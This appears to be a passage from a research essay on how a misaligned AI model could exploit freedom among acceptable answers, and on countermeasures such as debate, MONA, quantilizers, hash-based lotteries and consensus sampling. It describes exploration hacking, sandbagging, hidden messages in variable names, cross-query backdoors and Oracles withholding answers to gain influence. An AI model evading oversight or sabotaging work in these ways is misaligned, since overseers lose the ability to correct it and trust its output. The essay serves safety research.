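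The original debate proposal describes a version of this problem. Suppose a question involves a random simulation, such as 100 tosses of a fair coin, and a debater, Alice, reports heads every time. Each toss is plausible on its own, so a judge who examines any one toss finds nothing wrong, although the whole sequence has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Irving and colleagues saw that a misaligned debater could choose the noise in this way. Fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question would make the simulation deterministic, but they doubted that practical models could learn to play the resulting game and left the problem open.

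The safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers, and *UK AISI's Alignment Team* lists a formal definition of honesty, as distinct from correctness, among its open problems. Barnes and Christiano had a stricter goal, that a model recommending a plan because of its consequences should also tell people what those consequences are. A model that met this standard could not choose a program because it would help an attacker without saying so, but the debate theorems do not establish this kind of honesty.

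### Errors and failed training are different problems

A model might control where its errors fall. The theorem limits the share of wrong answers, and learning theory normally treats those as scattered at random, but *UK AISI's Alignment Team* warns that a sufficiently advanced model could choose them strategically. In the sabotage example above, ten errors in one run are enough for sabotage, and a model that made ten errors in every tenth run would still average one per run. Assuming the worst about each error does not help, so developers would need to limit the number of errors in any one run. If they could reduce that number to zero, this problem would disappear, but the model would still be free to choose among correct answers.

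Training might also never reach the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues worried about cycles in which both copies become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticises research on scalable oversight for neglecting this question, since the existence of a winning honest strategy does not mean that training can find it. The proof for prover-estimator debate likewise shows that a good Bob of modest size exists, but not how to train one. It constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that nobody can run, because each step needs the true answers. A model could also deliberately avoid moves that training would reward (exploration hacking), and Buhl and colleagues call the lack of any robust guarantee against this a major gap in their argument.

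According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, developers can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average payoff, which falls below a known threshold when she cannot support her answers. No such signal exists for how she chooses among correct answers. In the toy game, her payoff is 1 whether she chooses at random or always serves S.

Little experimental evidence exists yet on open-ended work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applied debate to training in which an AI model supplies the feedback, but left "fuzzy" tasks to future work. These tasks have no automatic measure of success and have the most free parameters.

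### Does the safety case deal with the choice?

The main argument of the safety case doesn't cover the AI's choice among acceptable answers because it is based on counting bad actions, and a correct answer chosen for a bad reason isn't one. Besides resetting the datacentre, Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers could add measures against suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods, but they don't specify any. They also propose asking a checker model whether a finished paper is informative. That would catch a useless paper, but it wouldn't show which of several informative papers serves a hidden goal.

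Buhl and colleagues' argument does not cover Pfau and Irving's research-advice example. In the imagined company, developers discuss ideas and priorities with a second copy of the model, the oracle, which cannot run code. Buhl and colleagues leave the oracle to a separate argument, which would have to cover misleading advice and which they do not provide.

### Would a high-stakes guarantee solve it?

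Pfau and Irving think a high-stakes guarantee would probably solve the problem. Such a guarantee has to exclude every vulnerability, including those that no test looks for. In the toy game, answer 3 would then count as wrong instead of correct. If every program the model can submit is free of vulnerabilities, the model can't help an attacker by choosing among them.

A guarantee of honesty works best when the harm is in a single answer. Variable names can spell out a hidden message without creating a vulnerability in any one program, and research advice can be sound but leave something out. A reply in the discussion under *Unexploitable search* describes a case where overseers can spot any single-step catastrophe but not preparations spread over many steps. A guarantee would cover that case only if it applied to whole series of answers.

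There is no guarantee even of honesty, which is the simpler kind. The debate theorem holds only on average, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not prove that the judge can tell who is right on every question. Even if 99.99% of answers are correct, one of the rest could be catastrophic. A model might also behave well in training and differently once the stakes are real.

Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend their argument to high-stakes settings, but are far from confident in either. One is to develop methods for finding situations where a model would misbehave, so that developers can train on them. The other is to have the model propose many candidate actions and to check them before it takes any. More candidates would help to avoid errors, but they would all come from the same model, so if it always prefers answer 3, most of them will be answer 3.

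## Can stricter judging remove the freedom to choose?

A developer who wants a model to have less choice could judge its answers more strictly. In the toy game, answers 1 to 4 all earned the same reward, so the model could always give answer 3 without losing reward. If a better judge detected that answer 3 served another purpose and scored it 0.9 instead of 1, training would push the model towards the other three.

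Stricter judging is unlikely to leave only one acceptable answer. A new check that half of the acceptable answers fail removes one bit of freedom, so removing 1,000 bits of freedom from a program would take 1,000 such independent checks. But developers only need checks that separate the answers serving a hidden goal from the rest, and it is hard to find a judge who can tell them apart.

### Comparing answers in pairs

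A reviewer who scores pieces of research advice one at a time may give most of the good ones the same mark. If the reviewer has to pick the better of two, small differences affect the choice, and training can reward the winner.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used this point against Pfau and Irving's research-advice example, in which the model leaves a problem unmentioned. If the model wrote two versions and only one named the problem, a reviewer able to recognise the problem would prefer that version. Greenblatt therefore calls the omission sandbagging, because the model is doing worse than it could. Pfau and Irving answer in a footnote that sandbagging usually means underperforming on a well-defined reward, whereas a model that omits the problem still earns a high reward.

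The two sides assume different rewards. A reviewer who scores the silent answer alone will accept it, but one who also sees the better answer will prefer the better one. However, reviewers can only compare answers that somebody has written. If the model names the problem once in a million answers, there is only about an 18% chance that it does so anywhere in 100,000 comparisons of two answers each. A person or another model could supply the missing answer, but only after noticing the problem.

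Comparing answers also doesn't help when the reviewer sees no difference between them. In the earlier example of two encryption libraries, a reviewer who doesn't know that one has a flaw has no reason to prefer a program that uses the other.

### Rewarding a critic

Greenblatt thinks the central case is an answer that does well on everything overseers can check at all, but also very subtly serves another aim or does harm. It might contain a security vulnerability, persuade the reader of something unrelated to the question, or rig an experiment to give the wrong conclusion.

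A critic can help with some of these. Developers train a second model to point out problems in the first model's answer, and reward it when a human judge accepts the objection. The judge then only has to recognise the flaw in the encryption library from the critic's explanation, not discover it unaided. Debate relies on the same idea.

For this to work, the critic must get more reward for real objections than for invented ones. Greenblatt adds that this must still be true after the first model has learned in training to avoid answers that look suspicious. If judges accept 70% of real objections and 40% of invented ones, the critic does best by looking for real flaws, but if they accept 40% of both, it gains nothing by looking.

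Greenblatt argues that if people could recognise a flaw once it was explained as well as possible, the remaining danger is *exploration hacking*. The critic would deliberately never try to expose the flaw, even though it could and training would reward it for doing so. He concedes that critique fails when even the best possible explanation would not let people recognise the flaw.

Pfau replied that research sabotage can differ from ordinary sandbagging in two ways. One is that a harmful answer may be easy to find but hard to explain. For instance, a model might have learned from a lot of code that a certain design tends to fail under heavy use, even though no model could give an argument for this that a reviewer could follow. Pfau hopes randomness would help here because it does not require anyone to explain what is wrong with an answer.

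The other is the earlier case of preparations spread over k steps. No judge sees the steps together, because each critic either sees only its own part of the work or has too much history to read. Checking combinations of answers quickly becomes impossible, since 1,000 answers form 499,500 pairs and about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

Greenblatt did not deny that such cases exist, but he claimed that the research-advice example isn't one of them. He would rather handle the hard cases by keeping a model close to what a person would do. The remaining dispute is mostly about how common the hard cases are, and neither side offers evidence on that.

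### Can a model avoid being corrected?

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model tries. In exploration hacking, a model influences the result of its training by changing what it tries. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, distinguish several forms. A model can hold back completely, so that its score never rises, or stop short of its best. It can also earn a near-perfect score while trying only the high-scoring answers that suit its preferences. This last form is very close to exploitable search, and training would reinforce it.

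Jang and colleagues tested whether models could resist training. They taught a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model to underperform on particular tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore its performance. Some versions kept underperforming on those tasks throughout this training while performing normally on others. On one coding benchmark, a model passed about 65% of test cases in ordinary conditions and about 20% when it saw a sign of a safety evaluation.

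The countermeasures worked well against these models. A monitor that read only their final outputs could tell them apart from models that were simply weak, and training on correct examples restored the coding ability within about 100 steps. Tasks that gave partial credit also made resistance harder. Frontier models (the most capable available) rarely showed exploration hacking when their instructions told them little more than that they were in training. When twelve of them could find details of their training in files, a judge model classed 18% to 23% of responses as exploration hacking. Many reasoned about their training without acting on it. Some of the models tested now have more capable successors.

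Training on correct examples requires having them, and nobody has an example of advice that names a problem no one has noticed. In Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, Greenblatt suggests training critics on flaws that people have inserted or already know about. A critic could still keep quiet about flaws it was confident no human would find. If it was wrong about one of these and was corrected, it might become more open about the others too. In earlier experiments with models that performed badly unless given a password, reinforcement learning restored performance reasonably efficiently, but not fast enough to suggest that one correction quickly leads to many others. Those models were not really misaligned, so the comparison is loose. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* calls the difficulty of preventing sandbagging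 highly uncertain and dependent on the domain.

Weak judges make it slower to correct a critic's bad habits. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to defer to a liar on health questions, which cut the share of lies it caught from 56% to 8%. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts. With a judge that never erred, the critic reached about 74% and was still improving when training ended, while a critic without the bad habit levelled off near 90%. The gap grew as the judge became less reliable, even though giving the correct verdict was always the best policy.

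In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues told debaters to give wrong answers on health questions only. The debaters did this clumsily and judges penalised them, but the habit faded only slowly. Training on other topics normally improved answers on health questions almost as much, but this transfer nearly disappeared when the debaters had the instruction. Brown and colleagues used small models and multiple-choice questions, which are far from the open-ended work that debate is for.

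Brown and colleagues also list what must happen for reinforcement learning to remove a habit. Training must create occasions for the habit, the model must sometimes depart from it, the departure must change the reward, the reward must change the model, and the change must carry over to other inputs. When a model chooses among equally good answers, departing from the habit doesn't change the reward, so the model doesn't need any strategy to preserve a hidden preference.

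The debate safety case has the same limit. Buhl and colleagues call for *exploration guarantees*, evidence that a model is not passing up much reward. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward does not fall much, that is evidence that she was not exploration hacking. Such a guarantee would help if a model loses reward by staying silent about a flaw, but not if it is choosing between two libraries that earn the same reward.

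### Asking the model

Developers could instead ask the model whether its answer could cause harm. If it chose a library because of a flaw, an honest reply would reveal the flaw without a critic having to find it.

Some experiments on training models to admit misbehavior are encouraging. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li and colleagues trained a model to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. This honesty carried over when the model was instructed to secretly pursue a harmful objective alongside a user's ordinary request. Questioning it detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The original model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report where it had cut corners or broken instructions. Its reports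 were usually accurate, and most of the errors came from honest confusion.

It is less clear that this would work on a misaligned model's choice among acceptable answers. The models in Li and colleagues' experiment were given a written objective. A model that acquired a goal during training might find it harder to describe. The teacher models in the subliminal learning experiments passed on a liking for owls or cats without trying to, so they had no plan to confess.

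A model's admissions are also easier to check than its denials. If it admits that it chose a library because of a flaw, developers can look for the flaw. If it says that nothing is wrong, confirming this is as hard as checking the original answer. Training can therefore reward true admissions, but it can penalise false denials only when somebody already knows the truth.

The wording of the question matters too. If asked whether a program could cause harm in some circumstances, an honest model would have to say yes for almost any program. It would be more useful to ask whether the model knows of any reason the developer would prefer a different acceptable answer. Even an honest model might say no when asked about a single answer, if the harm came only from the whole series of answers.

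### Judging by foresight

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes which consequences count towards the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to take a step now because it leads to a high reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train it to maximise only

r_I + r_A

at each step, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be in future. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what actually happens. The model can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

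An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how ordinary training can lead a model to use free parameters. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored better than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor almost never caught it mentioning one. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Either description would pass as a fair summary, so the model could use tone to signal nationality.

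With the same rewards, MONA produced a model that ignored nationality and scored about as well as cash flow allowed. In another experiment, a model wrote tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it had not written.

The estimate of future usefulness has to stay independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the summaries began to signal nationality again.

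Exploitable search doesn't depend on a later payoff, though, because each answer that serves the hidden goal can get full approval immediately. *MONA three month later* reports that, in a small grid-based game, MONA could remove a reward hack that a model started with. The hack involved blocking a camera, and the overseer's estimate did not favour that step, so training could correct it.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025) say in *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* that MONA offers no guarantees. A model might reason about its own goals and take a single step that commits its later selves to them, even though training gives it no incentive to do so. An overseer who can read the earlier steps of a task might notice this, but reading those steps does not help when the preparations are spread across separate jobs.

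MONA can also discourage good actions that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

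### Where the remaining mistakes are

Human review has a weakness even when no one has a hidden goal. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Pfau and Irving, consider using AI agents to do alignment research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much can be learned about a large model from an experiment on a much smaller one.

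Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 papers contain an error and reviewers catch 90 of them. In an idealised case, training eliminates every kind of error they catch, so 10 of the next 1,000 papers contain an error and reviewers miss all 10. A paper that passes review is about as likely to be wrong as before, at roughly 1%, and more review of the same kind will not help.

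A hidden goal would benefit from the same process. Each kind of vulnerability that reviewers learn to spot is penalized, which leaves the model with the kinds they can't spot. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones because agents make errors that people would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that tells the model it is being tested. Agents also produce far more work than people can read carefully, and people may eventually be unable to understand some of their arguments. Better training for reviewers and more structured discussion would help, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt these would be enough. Breaking a task into smaller questions, as debate does, still leaves some questions on which experts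 disagree.

Readers could respond by trusting AI research less. Much of the harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence, but readers would still need to know how much to discount the research. Suppose ten papers conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if they all rest on the same assumption. A stricter reviewer who reads one paper at a time would not see which case applies.

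## Would a random draw among acceptable answers be safe?

A developer who cannot tell which acceptable answers serve a hidden goal S could choose among them at random. A draw that doesn't depend on S serves it only by chance, and the developer doesn't need to know what S is.

A random draw also blocks hidden messages, because the choice doesn't depend on anything the model might encode. Separate draws aren't coordinated either, so they would almost never produce the ten-program backdoor described earlier.

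A random draw is only as safe as the answers it draws from. If 1 in 10,000 acceptable answers is harmful, a random draw will pick a harmful one 10,000 times less often than a model that always does. If half of them are harmful, it will pick one only half as often.

### How common are harmful answers?

Exploitable flaws are common in working code. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write 380,800 programs for 119 tasks, then tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack. Newer models wrote secure code more often than older ones, but all seven model families produced programs that worked but failed the security tests. Earlier studies they cite found vulnerabilities in at least 11% of 2,500 websites written by GPT-4 and at least 62% of 331,000 C programs from nine models.

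A developer can lower the rate by running security tests first and drawing only from the programs that pass. The tests remove common, known flaws, and the random draw makes it unlikely that a rare, unknown flaw gets through.

Random choice does little to help in Pfau and Irving's own example of research advice, where the harm is an omission. If only one acceptable answer in a million mentions the problem the team overlooked, a random draw will almost always return an answer that doesn't.

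The rate also depends on how the draw weights the answers. A draw that gave every passing program the same chance would mostly return programs padded to near the maximum length, because long programs vastly outnumber short ones. It makes more sense to weight each program by how likely a trusted programmer would be to write it.

### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a draw of this kind, which she called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that pursues its goal of making money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a *base distribution*, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction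 q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 its choice approaches the highest-scoring action the person might take.

To apply this to exploitable search, let the base distribution be the programs that trusted engineers would write, and rank them by visible reward. Let γ(a) be the probability of answer a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q so that the probabilities add up to 1. So for every answer,

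Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be any cost, such as the harm that an answer does by serving S. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)c(a)/q = E_γ[c]/q.

The expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so the bound holds for hidden goals nobody has thought of.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers in the base distribution is harmful and a quantilizer picks at random from the top 1% of answers (q = 1%). It then gives a harmful answer at most 1% of the time. For example, if there are a million equally likely answers, 100 of them are harmful. In the worst case, all 100 rank in the top 10,000, so a random pick from those 10,000 is harmful 1% of the time.

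A developer can get the same bound by drawing N = 1/q drafts from the base distribution and keeping the best. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the drafts, which happens with probability at most N × γ(a). The bound holds even if a misaligned model decides which draft is best. If 1 in 10,000 drafts from the base distribution is harmful, a model that picks a harmful draft whenever it can will succeed just under 1% of the time with 100 drafts. Choosing among 100 drafts gives it at most log₂100 (about 6.6) bits of freedom.

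This guarantee requires the random draw. Always taking the answer at the 99th percentile, which is good but not extreme, could be unsafe because that answer might have a probability of one in a billion in the base distribution and carry all the hidden cost. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee a strategy can offer depends on how much it raises the probability of any single action. Among strategies that never raise it by more than a factor of 1/q, a quantilizer gets the highest score.

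### Limits of the guarantee

The bound is useful only when the base distribution often produces acceptable answers. If just one draft in a million is acceptable, q has to be about one in a million, and a base rate of 1 in 10,000 then gives an upper limit of 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model as the base and concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model to the extent that it is more powerful. It also finds that the method takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. The language model may also be an untrustworthy base, since it could have hidden goals or imitate a person who does.

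The proof also fails if costs can be negative, meaning that an answer can turn out better than its score suggests. Suppose half of the actions in the base distribution do 1,000 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 1,000 units of unmeasured harm. Their average cost is zero, but a quantilizer might pick only from the harmful half. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, pure imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee. When the possible harm has a known limit but the good does not, either imitation or outright optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

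MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This matters for cross-query objectives because the factor of 1/q applies to each answer, so the factors multiply when a harm needs several answers. In the ten-program backdoor, a quantilizer with q = 1% could raise the chance of each feature from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The chance of all ten would rise from 10⁻³⁰ to as much as 10⁻¹⁰, which is still tiny but 10²⁰ times higher.

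Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. On all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human play did better by the designer's standard than agents trained to maximize the reward. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

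These quantilizers imitated the best recorded human games, a method that requires people who can already do the task. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

### Who makes the draw?

A quantilizer needs a trusted source of drafts, but for the hardest tasks only the untrusted model may be able to find a good answer. The developer could ask it to choose at random, but couldn't tell from one answer whether it had. Rolling dice to pick one of 100 drafts from the model doesn't help if all 100 serve S. Training the model itself to randomize has other problems.

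Fischer (2024) proposes a draw that the model cannot rig in *How to safely use an optimizer*. He imagines an Oracle, a powerful system that can find high-scoring answers to any problem but may choose among them for its own purposes. Let G be the set of acceptable answers and D the dangerous ones among them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set the score that an answer must reach to be acceptable.
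2. Choose a number m that is much larger than the size of D but smaller than the size of G.
3. Pick a random hash function that assigns every possible answer a value from 0 to m − 1.
4. Ask the Oracle for an acceptable answer whose hash value is 0.
5. Check the score and the hash value, and reject the answer if either is wrong.

Each answer has a 1 in m chance of getting the value 0, so the chance that at least one dangerous answer gets it is at most |D|/m, the sum of the dangerous answers' individual chances. About |G|/m acceptable answers should remain. Fischer uses a family of hash functions in which the values of any two answers are independent, so the chance that no acceptable answer remains is at most m/|G|.

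Suppose there are 10¹⁵ acceptable answers, 1,000 of them dangerous, and m is 10⁹. The chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most one in a million, and so is the chance that no acceptable answer survives. About a million acceptable answers remain, almost certainly none of them dangerous, so the Oracle can choose freely among them. It could still use that choice to send a hidden message of about 20 bits. Raising m towards 10¹⁵ would leave about one answer, and the result would be close to a uniform random draw from G.

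All this depends on D being far smaller than G. Fischer argues that an answer is dangerous only if it was strongly selected for another goal, and that such answers must be rare. He also assumes that the score captures what people want well enough for most acceptable answers to be safe.

In practice, nobody knows how large D and G are. Fischer suggests estimating the number of acceptable answers from similar problems with known solutions, but he is unsure how to choose m. If the Oracle finds no answer, its users might lower m and try again, so a deceptive Oracle could withhold safe answers until m is low enough for a dangerous one to survive. Fischer proposes comparing several Oracles to counter this, though he concedes that sufficiently capable ones might all adopt the same deception. He regards the procedure as a last resort and would prefer that nobody built such an Oracle.

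### Objections to the procedure

The writer Gwern objects in the comments that dangerous answers are not rare, because computer systems are insecure unless someone works hard to secure them. Gwern imagines asking an Oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan stores its data in MongoDB, a common database, and leaves out the step of setting a password. Within hours, strangers find the database and copy the Oracle from a backup. The Oracle did nothing suspicious, since most plans would have the same gap. Fischer replies that people could prevent such accidents by running the Oracle offline, on a different machine from the plan. Fischer also says that removing a superintelligent adversary is extremely useful even if ordinary mistakes remain.

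Gwern also argues that when unsafe answers are common, a very small amount of deliberate choice does a lot of damage. An Oracle with one bit of freedom could choose MongoDB over a safer database every time. A commenter, Lucius, pointed out that Fischer's procedure gives the Oracle less control than that. If two answers survive the hash, the Oracle can only choose between those two, and both may use the same database. If half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB, at least one of two random survivors will use it about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a single random draw. With 20 survivors, at least one is almost certain to use it. If 1 in 1,000 acceptable plans is dangerous, the chance that at least one survivor is dangerous is about 0.2% with two survivors and 2% with 20.

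The Oracle can also decline to answer. Lucius calculated that this gives it one bit of influence per question, or a kilobyte over about 8,000 questions. Fischer agreed and thought the danger could be considerably worse if people asked too many questions or made the hash condition too easy.

Declining to answer is especially useful to an Oracle when harmful answers are common. Suppose one answer survives each time and the Oracle replies only when that answer serves S. If half of the acceptable answers serve S, it will answer half of all questions, and every answer it gives will be harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 does, it will decline 999 questions out of 1,000, and its overseers should notice. Drawing a new hash function after each refusal makes this worse, because the Oracle can keep refusing until the surviving answer serves S.

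Another commenter highly doubted that dangerous answers are rare for the most ambitious tasks. Plans to transform the world would probably involve technology that could also take it over, so a randomly chosen plan might well be dangerous. The commenter thought the procedure looked very useful for less ambitious tasks.

### Random hash constraints

Fischer's lottery closely resembles an established method in theoretical computer science. In 1986, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed how to reduce a problem with many solutions to one with a single solution by adding random conditions. *BQP, meet NP* (2024) explains that their main idea was to use pairwise independent hash functions, which give any two different inputs hash values that behave like independent random draws.

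A k-bit hash assigns each answer a string of k zeros and ones. If the developer keeps only the answers whose string is all zeros, each answer survives with probability 2⁻ᵏ. With s acceptable answers, the average number of survivors is s/2ᵏ, and each extra bit halves it. Because s is unknown, the method tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, as *Quantum algorithm for Valiant-Vazirani reduction* (2026) describes. When 2ᵏ is between 8 and 16 times s, the chance that exactly one answer survives is at least about 6%, so trying a few dozen fresh hash functions will usually isolate a single answer.

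In Pfau and Irving's version for an AI model, the developer would demand an answer with a zero hash and raise k until the average reward drops, which happens when acceptable answers with a zero hash run out. The value of k where the reward drops measures how many acceptable answers there were. With the 1,000 answers from the earlier example, about eight survive at k = 7, one at k = 10 and usually none at k = 13, so the reward would start to fall around k = 10. Just before that, the model has almost no choice left among acceptable answers.

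In complexity theory, a solver does the hard search. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* (2013) describes methods for sampling almost evenly from all the solutions to a logical formula. They add random conditions on the variables and give the formula and conditions to a solver, which can handle both together. No comparable solver exists for finding a good program that also has a zero hash.

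A model could instead write one program after another until one has a zero hash. With a good hash, a near miss doesn't show the model what to change, so the search takes 2ᵏ drafts on average. For k = 20 that is about a million drafts, or roughly $10,000 at one cent each, which is expensive but feasible. For k = 30 it is about $10.7 million. For k = 1,000 it is about 10³⁰¹ drafts, which is infeasible.

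Pfau and Irving reject the method because k might have to be in the thousands or higher. If k is small, a model can get a zero hash by changing details that don't matter. Suppose a program with a deliberate flaw has 1,000 places where a space could be a tab. This gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions of the same flawed program, and with k = 20 about 2⁹⁸⁰ of them have a zero hash. The model can find one by swapping spaces for tabs, which takes about a million quick tries. To exclude every version, k would have to be above 1,000.

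The same point applies to Fischer's condition that D must be small, because D includes every version of each dangerous answer. Even if only a tiny fraction of acceptable answers are dangerous, m still has to exceed an enormous number. His choice of hash function can also give the model a shortcut. Many pairwise independent hash functions are linear, so a model could work out which spaces to change by solving simultaneous equations, as long as it had more free choices than k.

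Developers could reduce this problem by putting every program into a standard layout, with standard variable names, before computing the hash. Then only real differences between programs would change the hash. If about a million acceptable answers remained, k = 20 would be enough. This might work for short answers in a fixed format, but a long program still allows many choices of libraries, structure and order of steps.

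### Drawing from several models

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) avoid the search by comparing several models, some of which may be untrustworthy. Their method requires the probability that each model would write a given answer, which language models can compute. An answer that only one model would have written is suspicious, even if nothing in it looks wrong.

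Suppose a developer has three models and assumes that at least two are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the method picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then takes each model's probability of writing that answer, divides the average of the two lowest by the average of all three, and accepts the answer with the resulting probability. If the models would write the answer with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0 in a billion, the averages are 0.5 and 1 in a billion, so the method accepts it half the time. If only one model could have written the answer, the method always rejects it. If it accepts nothing in r rounds, it returns no answer.

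Kalai and colleagues prove that, under any definition of unsafe, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most r times the average for the two safest models. This bound has the same form as the quantilizer's, with r in place of 1/q. They also prove that an answer can leak at most log₂(r + 1) bits of a hidden message, which is about 2.3 bits for four rounds.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. Two sources generated ordinary images with Janus-Pro-7B, and a third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It gave no image for 37% of prompts with one round and always gave one with four. They present this as a sanity check, since the third source assigned a probability of 1 to its own image and was very easy to catch.

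Consensus sampling nearly always returns nothing when the safe models have almost no answers in common, which may happen with long texts. Running more rounds makes an answer more likely but weakens the safety guarantee. If two safe models overlap by 20%, Kalai and colleagues' formula gives about 22 rounds to bring the chance of no answer below 10%, and the bound on risk is then 22 times the safe models' risk. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to improve safety by identifying models that are unsafe for a task and excluding them from the decision.

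Consensus sampling also depends on having independent models. Three copies of one misaligned model would agree and pass. Even with independent models, the bound applies to one request at a time. At 2.3 bits per answer, 100 answers could leak about 230 bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an unsafe answer does not cover harm that arises only from several interactions, and a cross-query objective causes harm of that kind.

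## Can an entropy bonus make a model choose at random?

A developer could train a model to answer at random instead of drawing at random from its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not do this. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked a 6-billion-parameter model for a random integer between 0 and 100, and it heavily favoured some numbers. They then trained it with the same reward for every valid number. It learned to give mostly valid numbers, but still gave some far more often than others. Equal rewards likewise left the preference for answer 3 in place in the toy game.

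Pfau and Irving considered methods that reward randomness as well as good answers. They think such a method would mitigate exploitable search if training reached the optimum, but they expect training to fall short of it in practice.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

This method trains a policy π to maximise

E_π[R] + αH(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers to a request and α is the amount of reward that one unit of entropy is worth. Entropy is in nats here (one nat is about 1.44 bits), which keeps the formulas short. The best policy gives each answer y the probability

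π\*(y) = exp(R(y)/α) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R(y)/α) over all possible answers. This follows because, for every policy π,

E_π[R] + αH(π) = α log Z − α KL(π‖π\*).

The KL divergence, KL(π‖π\*), is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π = π\*.

Answers with equal rewards get equal probabilities. In the toy game with four correct answers, if α is small enough to make the wrong answers negligible, the model gives each correct answer a quarter of the time, including the one that serves a secret objective S. Small differences in reward cause little trouble. If the four answers score 1, 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997 and α is 0.01, their probabilities are about 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%.

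Now suppose the model uses two secret bits, z, to pick the answer, so that 00 gives answer 1, 01 gives answer 2 and so on. Once z is fixed, the answer is certain, so the entropy is zero and the objective is 1. A model that ignores z and chooses evenly gets 1 + α log 4. A model that sends one bit, by using z to pick between answers 1–2 and answers 3–4 and then choosing evenly within the pair, gets 1 + α log 2. Each bit the model sends lowers the objective by α log 2, so the best policy sends none.

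This works only if the bonus uses the model's probabilities given everything in its context, including z. If z varied at random, someone who saw only the answers would find all four about equally common and wrongly measure full entropy. Training can use these conditional probabilities because a language model calculates one for every token (word or piece of a word) it writes.

### GFlowNets

Bengio, Jain and colleagues developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), partly to propose molecules for drug discovery. Ordinary reinforcement learning often settled on one or a few high-scoring molecules. The researchers wanted a varied batch because the score was only a quick estimate of what a laboratory test would show.

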